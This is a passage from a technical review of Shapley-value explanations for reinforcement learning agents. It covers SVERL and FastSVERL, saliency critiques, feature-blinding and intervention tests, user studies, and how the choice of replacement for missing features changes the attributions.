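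Under this policy, only four board positions occur before a guess, so the attributions can be worked out exactly from the rules. The table covers one feature, the position clue for the first guess.

| Board | Guess | Behaviour: guess made | Behaviour: BA throughout | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | AA | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.08 |
| After AA | BA | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
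| After AA and BA | AB | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On the empty board, the missing clue shows that the game has just begun. The agent guesses AA only then, so the clue has a positive attribution for that guess. The expected return is also lowest then, at −1 compared with an average of −0.625 over the agent's experience, so the prediction attribution is negative. The outcome attribution is zero because all four codes are equally good first guesses.

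After the first guess, the position clue is 1, so the code must be AB or BA. An agent without this clue might waste a turn by guessing AA again or trying BB. The clue therefore matters to both the guess and the return. Its prediction attribution is negative because a clue of 0 would have been better, since it would have identified the code as BB. But the predicted return has risen from −1 to −0.5, so the negative attribution means that the clue is worse than it might have been, not that the agent's prospects have declined.

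By the third guess, the first clue has lost nearly all its influence on all three targets, although its value is still 1 and the policy is the same. The clue is now redundant because the second guess and its clues identify the code by themselves. Each of those four cells has an attribution of about 0.20 for behaviour and outcome, and 0.11 for prediction. Reading the behaviour trace as a record of reliance would be partly right here, since the agent could now do without the first clue, but the clue lost its influence because better information arrived.

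The guess changes from AA to BA to AB, so the first behaviour column contains the switching-target error described earlier. With BA as the target throughout, the clue starts at −0.07 instead of 0.12. The outcome and prediction columns do not have this problem because there is only one return to explain.

### Checking one target against another

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values measure contributions and do not reveal how the agent reaches its decisions. They recommend treating any account of the agent's reasons as a hypothesis, and the three targets make some hypotheses easy to check. In a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and two mines, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome attributions. A natural hypothesis is that the agent is more likely to open a square when it sees that the square is unopened. The behaviour attributions supported this, as they were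 positive for opening those squares.

The guess was incomplete. One move earlier, seeing one of the mined squares unopened also made the agent more likely to open it, but that square had no negative outcome attribution. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing it unopened raised the probability of the best move by much more.

A mistake in the 2023 paper shows how persuasive an untested explanation can be. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the paper reported that the taxi's $y$-coordinate contributed more to the return than its $x$-coordinate. It explained, plausibly, that a taxi that knows only $x$ might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and be penalized. Beechey and colleagues later discovered that they had swapped the two values, and that $x$ contributes more. They say the original reasoning was not entirely wrong, but considered only some of the subsets that a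 Shapley value averages over.

Explaining only the chosen action can mislead too. In another of the 2023 grids, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, but they contribute equally to the return because seeing $x$ also makes the worst move more likely. An attribution for the best move doesn't reflect which other moves the agent might make instead.

### What the agent knows afterwards

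The outcome function has to specify how long the information is missing, and this choice can change the attributions a great deal. Beechey and colleagues' five-state grid is small enough to show this. It has two columns of four squares, except that the left column is missing its second square from the bottom. The top square of each column is a goal. The agent starts in either bottom corner, with the same rewards as before, and a blocked move gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in place. The best policy is to go east from the bottom left and north from everywhere else, which gives a return of 6 from the bottom left and 7 from the bottom right.

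In the bottom-left corner, the four values of the outcome function are as follows.

| Coordinates available | Probability of going east | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 |
| $y$ only | 1/3 | 4 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

The agent spends a seventh of its steps in this corner, so without coordinates it goes east with probability 1/7. Otherwise it goes north into the gap, and it needs seven attempts on average to get out. The attribution of $x$ is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and that of $y$ is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

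If the agent then moves to the bottom right, the outcome attribution of $y$ drops from 2 to −0.17, while its behaviour attribution for going north stays at −0.10. In both corners, knowing only that it is in the bottom row makes the agent less likely to go north. This helps on the left, where north is blocked, and hurts on the right, where north is correct. A trace of the behaviour attribution would be flat even though the feature's contribution to the return changed sign. Of the papers' examples, this is the best argument for plotting both.

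But the size of the drop depends on how long the agent is assumed to lack its coordinates. The seven attempts arise because the agent lacks them every time it is in the corner and does not remember that its last move failed. If it lacked them for only one step, its expected return would be 5.14 instead of 0, and $x$ and $y$ would share 0.86 instead of 6. If it lacked them for the rest of the episode, its expected return would be −0.5, and they would share 6.5.

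The 2023 paper includes this last version and calls it global, as opposed to local. Local and global attributions can differ on whether a feature helps. In the bottom-right corner, the local attribution of $y$ is −0.17 and the global one is 0, because knowing $y$ helps the agent further up the column as much as it hurts in the corner.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the local version for explaining a state because it isolates the information available there. This makes sense for a trace, in which each point should describe one step. For continuous control, however, a local explanation may be of little use. The swimmer will almost never return to exactly the same eight observations, so the missing information would affect one step in a run of 1,000, and the effect on the return would usually be tiny and hard to measure. Researchers who blind an agent to a feature for a whole episode are measuring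 something closer to the global version.

The outcome function also depends on what the agent does after a mistake. When the uninformed car turns left at the first junction, it takes a route it normally never uses, and its return is 8 only if its policy also works there. This is safe to assume for an optimal policy, but a trained neural network may behave badly in situations it rarely saw in training. Part of the credit given to a feature would then reflect the agent's inability to recover.

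### Comparing two actions

Shi and colleagues object that SVERL explains the return without explaining why the agent preferred one action to another. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values use the difference between two Q-values as the characteristic function:

$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a) .$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, $a$ is an alternative and $Q^C$ comes from training with only the features in $C$. A second version averages the difference over the alternatives. In one grid square where moving right is best, the two coordinates have attributions of 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action, and 3.2 and 5.8 for an alternative. The counterfactual values are therefore 0 and 2, so the method attributes the whole advantage of moving right to the second coordinate, which the move changes.

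By linearity, this is just one set of attributions minus another, and the same subtraction would work for SVERL's behaviour or prediction values. The objection is fair for outcome attributions, but SVERL's behaviour attributions do cover individual actions. Training on each subset also changes what the attributions measure, because an agent that learned without a feature may have found another way to do the task. Its Q-values therefore need not show how the original agent would perform without that feature.

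### FastSVERL and the cost of the calculation

Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. One explanation can require averaging over every state for every subset of the features. For Minesweeper's 16 features and roughly 175,000 states, that means up to 11 billion terms. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek presented at NeurIPS in 2025, replaces these calculations with neural networks.

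The first network learns the characteristic function for behaviour or prediction. During training, the researchers replace the hidden features with a value that never occurs and have the network predict the original output, such as an action's probability. Many states look identical once some features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average output over those states, which is the characteristic function. A second network learns to output all the features' Shapley values at once, using the same weighting of subsets as KernelSHAP. The researchers then split any difference between the sum of these values and the correct total equally among the features.

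Outcomes need another network because hiding a feature at one step can affect rewards many steps later. Every combination of a state $s_e$ to explain and a subset $C$ defines a slightly different policy, and estimating the return of each one separately would be hopeless. FastSVERL trains a single value network $V(s \mid s_e, C)$ that receives the combination as an extra input. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training reduces the error

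$$\bigl(r + \gamma V(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C)\bigr)^2 ,$$

with a periodically updated copy of the network supplying the first value. The estimate for each state thus builds on the estimate for the next one, so the network never has to wait for a complete episode. The moves can come from running the partly informed policies. Alternatively, a version that learns Q-values can reuse moves stored from the agent's own training. In a two-guess Mastermind game the stored moves gave faster progress, but they help only if they include the situations that a partly informed agent would reach.

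When nobody can run the finished agent to collect new data, the stored states come from earlier policies $\pi_t$, which visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek weight each stored state by $\pi(s_t,a_t)/\pi_t(s_t,a_t)$, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This lowered the error in Mastermind, but not as much as collecting new data did. In a small grid, the weights increased the error unless the researchers rescaled them within each batch.

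There is a theoretical reason to doubt this correction. The quantity being weighted depends on the state but not on the recorded action. If the old policy gave every action some chance, the average weight in any state is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_t(s,a)} = 1 .$$

With enough data, the weights should therefore leave the mix of states unchanged, even though that mix is what needed correcting. The measured improvement must come from something else, such as the rescaling or the limited amount of data.

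FastSVERL uses the same weights when the policy is still changing, because most of the stored data then come from older versions of the agent. Its explanations keep up with the changing policy only if they are updated frequently, as described in the first section.

In the two-guess game, which has 8 features and 53 states, all the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 over 20 training runs. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, and six of the nine attributions for the guess made, the outcome and the prediction in the three-guess table above are smaller than that in magnitude. The actual errors may be well under the limit, but the limit alone does not guarantee that a small attribution has the right sign. Errors also accumulate, because each network learns from the output of the one before it.

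The amount of training needed grows slowly with the size of the problem. Beechey and Şimşek trained behaviour explanations for Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. In every case the first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million. They could not compare the results with exact values, so these figures show that training stabilises but not that the explanations are correct. Replacing the first network with randomly sampled states halved the training time in the two-guess game and was more accurate. It saved little time when explaining outcomes, because most of that time goes into training the value network.

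Outcome explanations are the least certain. Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that the value network converges, and in the large games they stopped training it after a fixed number of updates. The network trained on the value network's output had a final error of 0.16 with 24 features and 0.76 with 36, although the rewards were also larger in the bigger games. All the experiments used discrete states and actions. Applying the method to the swimmer would require estimating how often every combination of eight continuous observations occurs, which Beechey and Şimşek identify as a key challenge for extending the method.

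## The view that attributions are hypotheses to be tested by intervention

Beechey and colleagues advise treating explanations as hypotheses. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen had earlier taken a stronger version of this position in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, published in its final form in 2020. They argue that a saliency map can suggest what an agent is doing, but that this is weak evidence until someone changes the situation and checks that the agent responds as expected.

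Atrey and colleagues first collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to infer something about what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experiment. In one of these, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path from its training. The agent went past without eating it. The other 43 claims came without a test, including the claim that a Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. It is hard to imagine how to test some of the others, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

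### Turning a reading into a prediction

To make a claim testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. For example, a claim about Breakout could be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. A claim in this form predicts what should happen if someone moves the tunnel.

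The slope check suggested earlier for the swimmer has the same form. If the policy's response to the sideways velocity reversed at step 10, increasing the velocity slightly should now lower the torque instead of raising it.

The kind of intervention matters too. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces images that the game could never show, and a network's response to such images may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and had the game render the resulting image. They used ToyBox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that researchers can adjust every object. They looked for changes that keep the concept in question intact, such as moving the whole wall of bricks sideways, which preserves a tunnel through it.

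They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and computed three kinds of saliency. Perturbation saliency is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Object saliency masks a whole object and measures the change in the Q-values. Jacobian saliency uses the gradient of the output.

If the Breakout agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that a rise in saliency after an event does not show that the event caused it. Likewise, a jump in an attribution trace after an event does not show that the event caused the jump.

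However, the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so it does not show whether the agent aims at tunnels. An agent might aim at tunnels on one side of the screen without having learned about tunnels on the other. In that case, the original interpretation would be correct for the frames it described but would not hold in general.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. The loss of reward confirms that the score mattered to this agent, as the saliency had suggested, but the saliency did not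 indicate how badly each change would affect its play.

They also noticed that enemies seemed more salient when close to the player. They checked this first in ordinary play and then by moving the enemies. The table gives the range of correlations for each method.

| Correlation | Object | Perturbation | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward with change in saliency, score altered | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
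| Enemy's distance with its saliency, ordinary play | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.15 to −0.06 |
| Enemy's distance with its saliency, enemies moved | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0 |

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency for any method, but this understates their result for perturbation saliency. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when closer. When they moved the enemies experimentally, only one of the five still showed the pattern, and weakly. Someone who only observed ordinary play would have believed in a regularity that mostly disappeared in the experiment. The correlations of exactly zero for Jacobian saliency look like a failed calculation, because they are reported with p-values of 0, whereas a correlation of exactly zero has a p-value of 1.

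They also describe the object-saliency correlations in the score experiment as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their figures show p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values appear to be calculated as if 1,000 successive steps were independent observations, though, so the small size of the correlations is a better guide than their p-values.

Beylier and colleagues accept that attention measurements alone cannot show whether a policy uses a feature, so their method for tracking attention during training also includes behavioural tests. For example, they change the colours of the bricks in Breakout to see whether agents with different attention patterns also differ in robustness.

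### Blinding the agent to one feature

Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP values by blinding, which means running an agent with one feature replaced by a constant, here the feature's average. They computed SHAP values for 1,000 moments from ten episodes and averaged the absolute values over moments and actions to get each feature's importance. Then they blinded each feature in turn, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the average return. They did this in six tasks. If the importance values reflect what the agent needs, blinding a more important feature should leave a lower return, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

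| Task | Features | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar Lander (a spacecraft) | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is valuable for these agents but that its importance values should be interpreted with caution. The correlations are also less precise than they look, because each uses only one data point per feature of the task. A standard 95% confidence interval is about −0.98 to −0.57 for Swimmer and −0.62 to 0.58 for Hopper.

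In Hopper, hiding any feature caused almost the same collapse, so the importance values had hardly any difference in return to predict. Videos of the worst mismatches, where hiding a feature of low importance ruined the return, showed why. The robots fell over, which a swimmer cannot do, or one of their observations left the range that the environment treats as healthy, ending the episode.

Averaging can easily hide a feature that prevents falls. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 0.01 at 990 steps out of 1,000, and of 0.5 at the ten steps when the robot is about to fall. Its average attribution is about 0.015, far below that of a feature that contributes a steady 0.1 but only affects stride length. An attribution trace would be more useful here because it would show the ten spikes.

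To test whether the task itself required all eleven features, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents from scratch, each with one observation fixed at zero. Most of them reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. Only the angles of the torso and thigh and the angular velocity of the foot were harder to do without. So most of the features were indispensable to the original agent but not to the task. The original importance values did not predict the new agents' returns either, which is to be expected because those values describe a different network.

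Even in Swimmer, the average return can mislead. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of the front tip, the agent swam either very well or very badly, so the average fell between the two groups of episodes and represented neither. The rear rotor has to swing to the opposite side from the tip. Without the angle, the policy still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so it doesn't show which side the tip is on. A torque that suits one side brings the swimmer to a standstill on the other.

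Hiding several features at once often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had done little. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP fails because it cannot handle interactions between features. Shapley values do include interactions, but they divide them among the features. Car B from the first section needs only one of its sign's two features, so hiding either changes nothing, while hiding both lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5. Hiding a single feature measures what it adds when all the others are present, which is zero here. The Shapley value also counts what the feature adds when others are missing, and gives each feature 0.25. The two measures would therefore disagree for some policies even if both explained the same output without error.

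### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the analyst alters the input and records the policy's action without executing it. Bezold and colleagues' sweeps were open-loop tests, and so are CPD scores. In a closed-loop test, the altered action takes effect, so the environment moves to a different state and the policy then has to act on that state. Blinding is a closed-loop test, as was altering the score in Amidar.

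A toy robot shows how the same attributions can pass one test and fail the other. Its lean $\theta$ grows by 5% per step if nothing corrects it, and a signal $p$, which alternates between 1 and −1, sets the rhythm of its stride. The stride takes up a torque of $0.5p$, and only the rest of the torque affects the lean:

$$a_t = 0.5\,p_t + 0.1\,\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = 1.05\,\theta_t - (a_t - 0.5\,p_t).$$

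With both features available, the lean shrinks by 5% per step. Suppose the lean averages zero and is currently 0.01. Its attribution is then 0.001, and the attribution of $p$ is 0.5 or −0.5. An open-loop test confirms both figures, because replacing the lean with its average changes the torque by 0.001 and replacing $p$ changes it by 0.5.

If the analyst hides the lean for the whole episode, the torque is still almost exactly right at first. But nothing corrects the lean any more, so it grows from 0.01 to 1 in 95 steps. If the robot falls when the lean reaches 1, hiding the lean makes it fall, even though the lean's attribution is tiny. Hiding $p$ ruins the stride, but the lean never exceeds about 0.51 and the robot stays up. The attributions describe the policy correctly at each step, but they don't include how the environment turns a tiny error into a fall.

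Anyone who explains actions therefore has a good reply to results like those for Hopper. SHAP divided up the torques, whereas blinding measured the return, a different quantity with its own target in SVERL. Engelhardt and colleagues note that they could have used the return as the characteristic function but left this for later because of the computation required. A failed return test does not refute an attribution of the action, but an open-loop test could, for example if replacing a feature in the recorded states changed the torques in ways that the characteristic function did not predict.

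The reply also limits how the attributions can be used. If they concern only the torque, a small attribution doesn't justify leaving a sensor off the robot. Swimmer's correlation of −0.909 is then also only indirect evidence that its attributions are right. The correlation is not evidence about timing, because Engelhardt and colleagues averaged the attributions over time and hid each feature for entire episodes. A closed-loop test of a trace would have to hide the feature at particular moments.

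### Hiding an input during one phase of a task

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) runs tests of this kind on OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The model receives four types of input: a fixed camera's image, a wrist camera's image, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction. Each time it runs, it returns the next eight actions. The tests used 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot manipulation.

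For each task, they recorded one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at the points where the average action changed most. Each player in their Shapley calculation is one of four input types in one phase, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, so a task with five phases has 20 players. The characteristic function $V(S)$ is the probability that the robot completes the task when only the inputs in $S$ are real. They replace the other inputs with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction.

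Kim and Park reran the task from the start for each coalition they sampled, so a bad movement in phase 1 changes what the cameras show in phase 2. They used 128 random orders of the players. With 20 players, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs per task. An exact calculation would require evaluating more than a million coalitions.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In one group of ten tasks, the instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later. These results come from removing the input and observing whether the robot succeeded or failed, so they are better evidence than any attribution trace that the inputs an agent needs can change within an episode.

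The changes were often partial, though. The 30 tasks have 114 boundaries between phases, and the leading inputs changed completely at only 37 of them. At another 55, the leading set changed but kept at least one member, which can happen because Kim and Park count tied inputs as joint leaders. Sampling error may also explain some of the changes. In a simulated game with known answers, the average error with 128 orders was as much as about 0.03. Twenty players share a total of at most 1, or at most 0.05 each on average, so errors of that size could easily change which one leads.

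Kim and Park compared ways of ranking the players by hiding the top-ranked ones and measuring how much success fell, then keeping only the top-ranked ones and measuring how much success returned. The scores below summarise the results for the top one to five players, and higher is better in both columns.

| Ranking based on | Hiding the top players | Keeping only the top players |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
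| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success when hiding one player | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The fourth row is an open-loop ranking. It achieves about three-quarters of the full method's improvement over chance at finding inputs whose loss causes failure, but only a quarter at finding inputs that are enough for success by themselves. So the action's sensitivity to an input is a useful first guess at whether that input matters for success. The comparison also favors the full method, because Kim and Park used success both to compute it and to judge it. The full method's small lead over the ranking within each phase is not statistically clear.

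Kim and Park also measured whether an early player $i$ and a later player $j$ depend on each other:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[V(S\cup\{i,j\}) - V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S\cup\{j\}) + V(S)\bigr],$$

where the average is over coalitions $S$ of the other players. A positive value means that the two add more together than separately. A negative one suggests that either can replace the other. For car B's sign, the same formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

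Among the 1,046 pairs with a negative value, the later input raised the probability of success by 0.025 when the earlier one was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. This 3.3-fold difference, which Kim and Park present as a finding, follows from how they selected the pairs, since a negative value means that the later input adds more without the earlier one. New runs for selected pairs provide better evidence, with the interaction averaging 0.182 for 52 strongly positive pairs and −0.066 for 38 strongly negative ones. The evidence that early and late inputs work together is therefore stronger than the evidence that they replace each other.

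The reruns also show that a robot can finish its task without returning to its original path. Kim and Park looked at the negative pairs in which losing the earlier input had pushed the gripper off course. In 62.5% of these cases, the later input made up for the loss in task success but did not bring the gripper back to its original path. A test that compared only actions or movements with the original run would have counted these cases as failures.

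Kim and Park set the phases by the timing of the one successful run, which is a weak point of the method. A robot slowed by a missing input may still be reaching for an object when the lifting phase begins. They also tested only one model, in simulation, and hid whole types of input instead of individual features. But the procedure would be simple to adapt to the swimmer. An analyst could hide the sideways velocity only from step 10 to step 25, let the episode continue, and compare the return with the returns from hiding it during other stretches of the same length.

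### Whether people understand agents better

Readers might learn nothing from an attribution even if it matches the policy perfectly. In Greydanus and colleagues' student survey, 67.7% of those who watched the saliency videos correctly named the hint pixels as what the hint-dependent agent attended to. This result is encouraging, but the pixels were in the same place in every frame, which made them easy to spot.

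*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study with 133 people and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the ordinary score, one only to eat power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Some participants watched short, randomly chosen clips of each agent, and others watched short clips of moments when the agent's choice of action made a large difference to its expected return. About half of each group also saw saliency as a green overlay.

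Saliency produced no statistically significant improvement. With random clips, it raised the share of correct answers about which of two agents played better from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With the selected clips, the share was about 70% with or without saliency. Participants also had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. With random clips, their average score on this task fell from 1.5 to 0.73 when saliency was added. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, and their p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

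Showing better moments helped more, raising the score for picking objects from 1.5 to 2.5 without any saliency. An analyst who plots 70 steps of a 1,000-step episode also chooses which moments to show, and that choice may affect readers more than the attributions do.

Participants found the overlay hard to follow in a moving video, and most of their justifications did not mention it. Some pilot participants thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. A printed trace would be easier to follow than a video, but readers could misinterpret it in the same way. The 19 participants with AI training seemed to benefit more from saliency when comparing agents, though they were too few to test this properly.

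Earlier studies also had mixed results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that people predicted an agent's behaviour no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a strategy game. They did significantly better than a control group only if they saw both saliency maps and bars showing the types of reward the agent expected. But a longer account of the same study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported that the combination was mentally demanding, and that in some situations the people who saw it were the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

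In a newer study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. They showed 100 participants an explanation of one of an agent's decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations during its training, 34.9% with a summary of its expected rewards, and only 22.5% with a saliency map. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

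This study used SARFA, a saliency method that *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced to highlight what is relevant to one particular action. In that paper's own study with chess positions, people found SARFA's maps easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. A map that explains one move may contain too little information to identify a goal, so the low score doesn't show that SARFA explains moves badly.

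Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood. Those who felt confident or very confident about a saliency map were right 23.9% of the time, about the same as those who felt neutral. This supports Gyevnar and Towers, who argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers rely too much on asking people how good an explanation seems and should measure what people can do with it.

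No published study appears to have tested whether people predict or judge an agent better after seeing SHAP traces. Two projects that use SHAP, *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), included human studies, but both gave participants a simplified policy to evaluate. In *ReShap*, participants used a simplified policy, such as a decision tree, to work out the agent's next action, then rated their trust in clips of the original and simplified agents.

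## Whether the result depends on what replaces a missing feature

Every Shapley value and blinding experiment requires a substitute for the hidden feature. Two analysts who choose different substitutes can get different attribution traces from the same policy and episode. The choice can shift a peak by one or more time steps, give credit to a feature the policy never reads, or make a trace drift while the agent's input and output stay constant.

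### Filling in with or without regard to the known features

KernelSHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. This is independent replacement, also known as marginal or interventional replacement. If $x_C$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar C}$ for the missing ones, its characteristic function is

$$v_{\text{ind}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr].$$

Conditional replacement uses only values that occur together with the known ones:

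$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\bigr].$$

SVERL's functions for behaviour and predictions are conditional. Conditional and marginal replacement give the same result if the features are independent, but the parts of a moving body rarely move independently.

One example is a joint that swings back and forth. In suitable units its position is $x = \sin\theta$ and its velocity is $v = \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ increases at a constant rate, so every state lies on the circle $x^2 + v^2 = 1$. Position and velocity are uncorrelated over a full cycle, but the position determines the velocity up to its sign. The table shows the attributions for three policies, where $c = x^2 - 0.5$ is the torque minus its average.

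| Policy | Independent: position | Independent: velocity | Conditional: position | Conditional: velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only: $x^2$ | $c$ | 0 | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Velocity only: $1 - v^2$ | 0 | $c$ | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |
| Cancelling terms: $x^2 + 10(x^2 + v^2 - 1)$ | $11c$ | $-10c$ | $c/2$ | $c/2$ |

All three policies produce the same torque at every moment of the swing, because the bracket in the last one is zero on the circle. Conditional replacement gives them identical traces, so it can't show which sensor a policy reads. The two features share the attribution because either one is enough to work out the torque. Independent replacement can show which sensor a policy reads, but for the policy with cancelling terms it gives traces that reach 5.5 and −5, while the torque stays between 0 and 1. These values come from combinations the joint never reaches, such as $x = 1$ and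 $v = 1$. They are useful for judging what a broken sensor could do, but they describe normal movement poorly. A trained network may well contain similar cancelling terms, since its training didn't constrain its output for such combinations.

A linear policy would give these two features the same traces either way, because knowing the position does not change the average velocity. Two neighbouring joints are different. Suppose joint 2 runs 60° ahead of joint 1, which makes their correlation 0.5, and the torque equals $x_1$. Independent replacement gives $x_1$ to joint 1 and nothing to joint 2. Conditional replacement gives

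$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.25\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.25\,x_2 .$$

The trace of joint 2 now oscillates regularly, although the policy ignores that joint. The trace of joint 1 also peaks 14° later than the joint itself. One oscillation of the swimmer lasts about 35 steps, so this lag is more than one step, and the timing of a peak therefore also depends on the replacement.

### The case for each choice

Sarpong and Commey summarise a long-running dispute over how to replace a missing feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost every purpose, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management, because independent replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

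Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) argue that the choice of replacement should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement. This was to be expected, since the test, like independent replacement, changed some features and left the others alone. But it is the right test for someone who wants to know how the model will respond to such changes.

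By contrast, conditional replacement worked better when Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional replacement spread the credit over the group and so recovered more of the 40 genes. In this case, the model was used only to learn about the disease. For most explanations, which are meant to describe the model itself, Chen and colleagues recommend independent replacement.

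The main objection to conditional replacement is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model that outputs the first of two binary features. If the second feature matches the first 90% of the time and both equal 1, the first gets an attribution of 0.3 and the second gets 0.2. The paper proposes a compromise that keeps independent replacement but restricts it to realistic inputs.

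It can be useful to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, a lender's model might exclude ethnicity but use a postcode that stands in for it, and conditional replacement could expose this by giving ethnicity credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this use but finds serious difficulties with both kinds of replacement. Conditional replacement requires an additional model of how the features are related, while independent replacement tests the original model on inputs outside its training data.

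In reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional replacement, though their framework allows either. They reject feeding the policy a special value that means "missing", because a policy that never received this value in training has not learned that meaning. Their conditional function describes the best guess at the agent's action from partial information. Independent replacement is the better default for checking whether the policy has begun to use an input differently, because it gives an ignored feature a flat trace at zero. With conditional replacement, that feature's trace can rise and fall because of a correlated feature.

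### Conditional replacement needs a good model

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) measured how well such methods work in practice. They generated artificial movement data from known distributions so they could calculate the correct attributions for both kinds of replacement. The players were time windows or body joints. The error score is one minus the correlation between the estimated and correct attributions, so zero is perfect.

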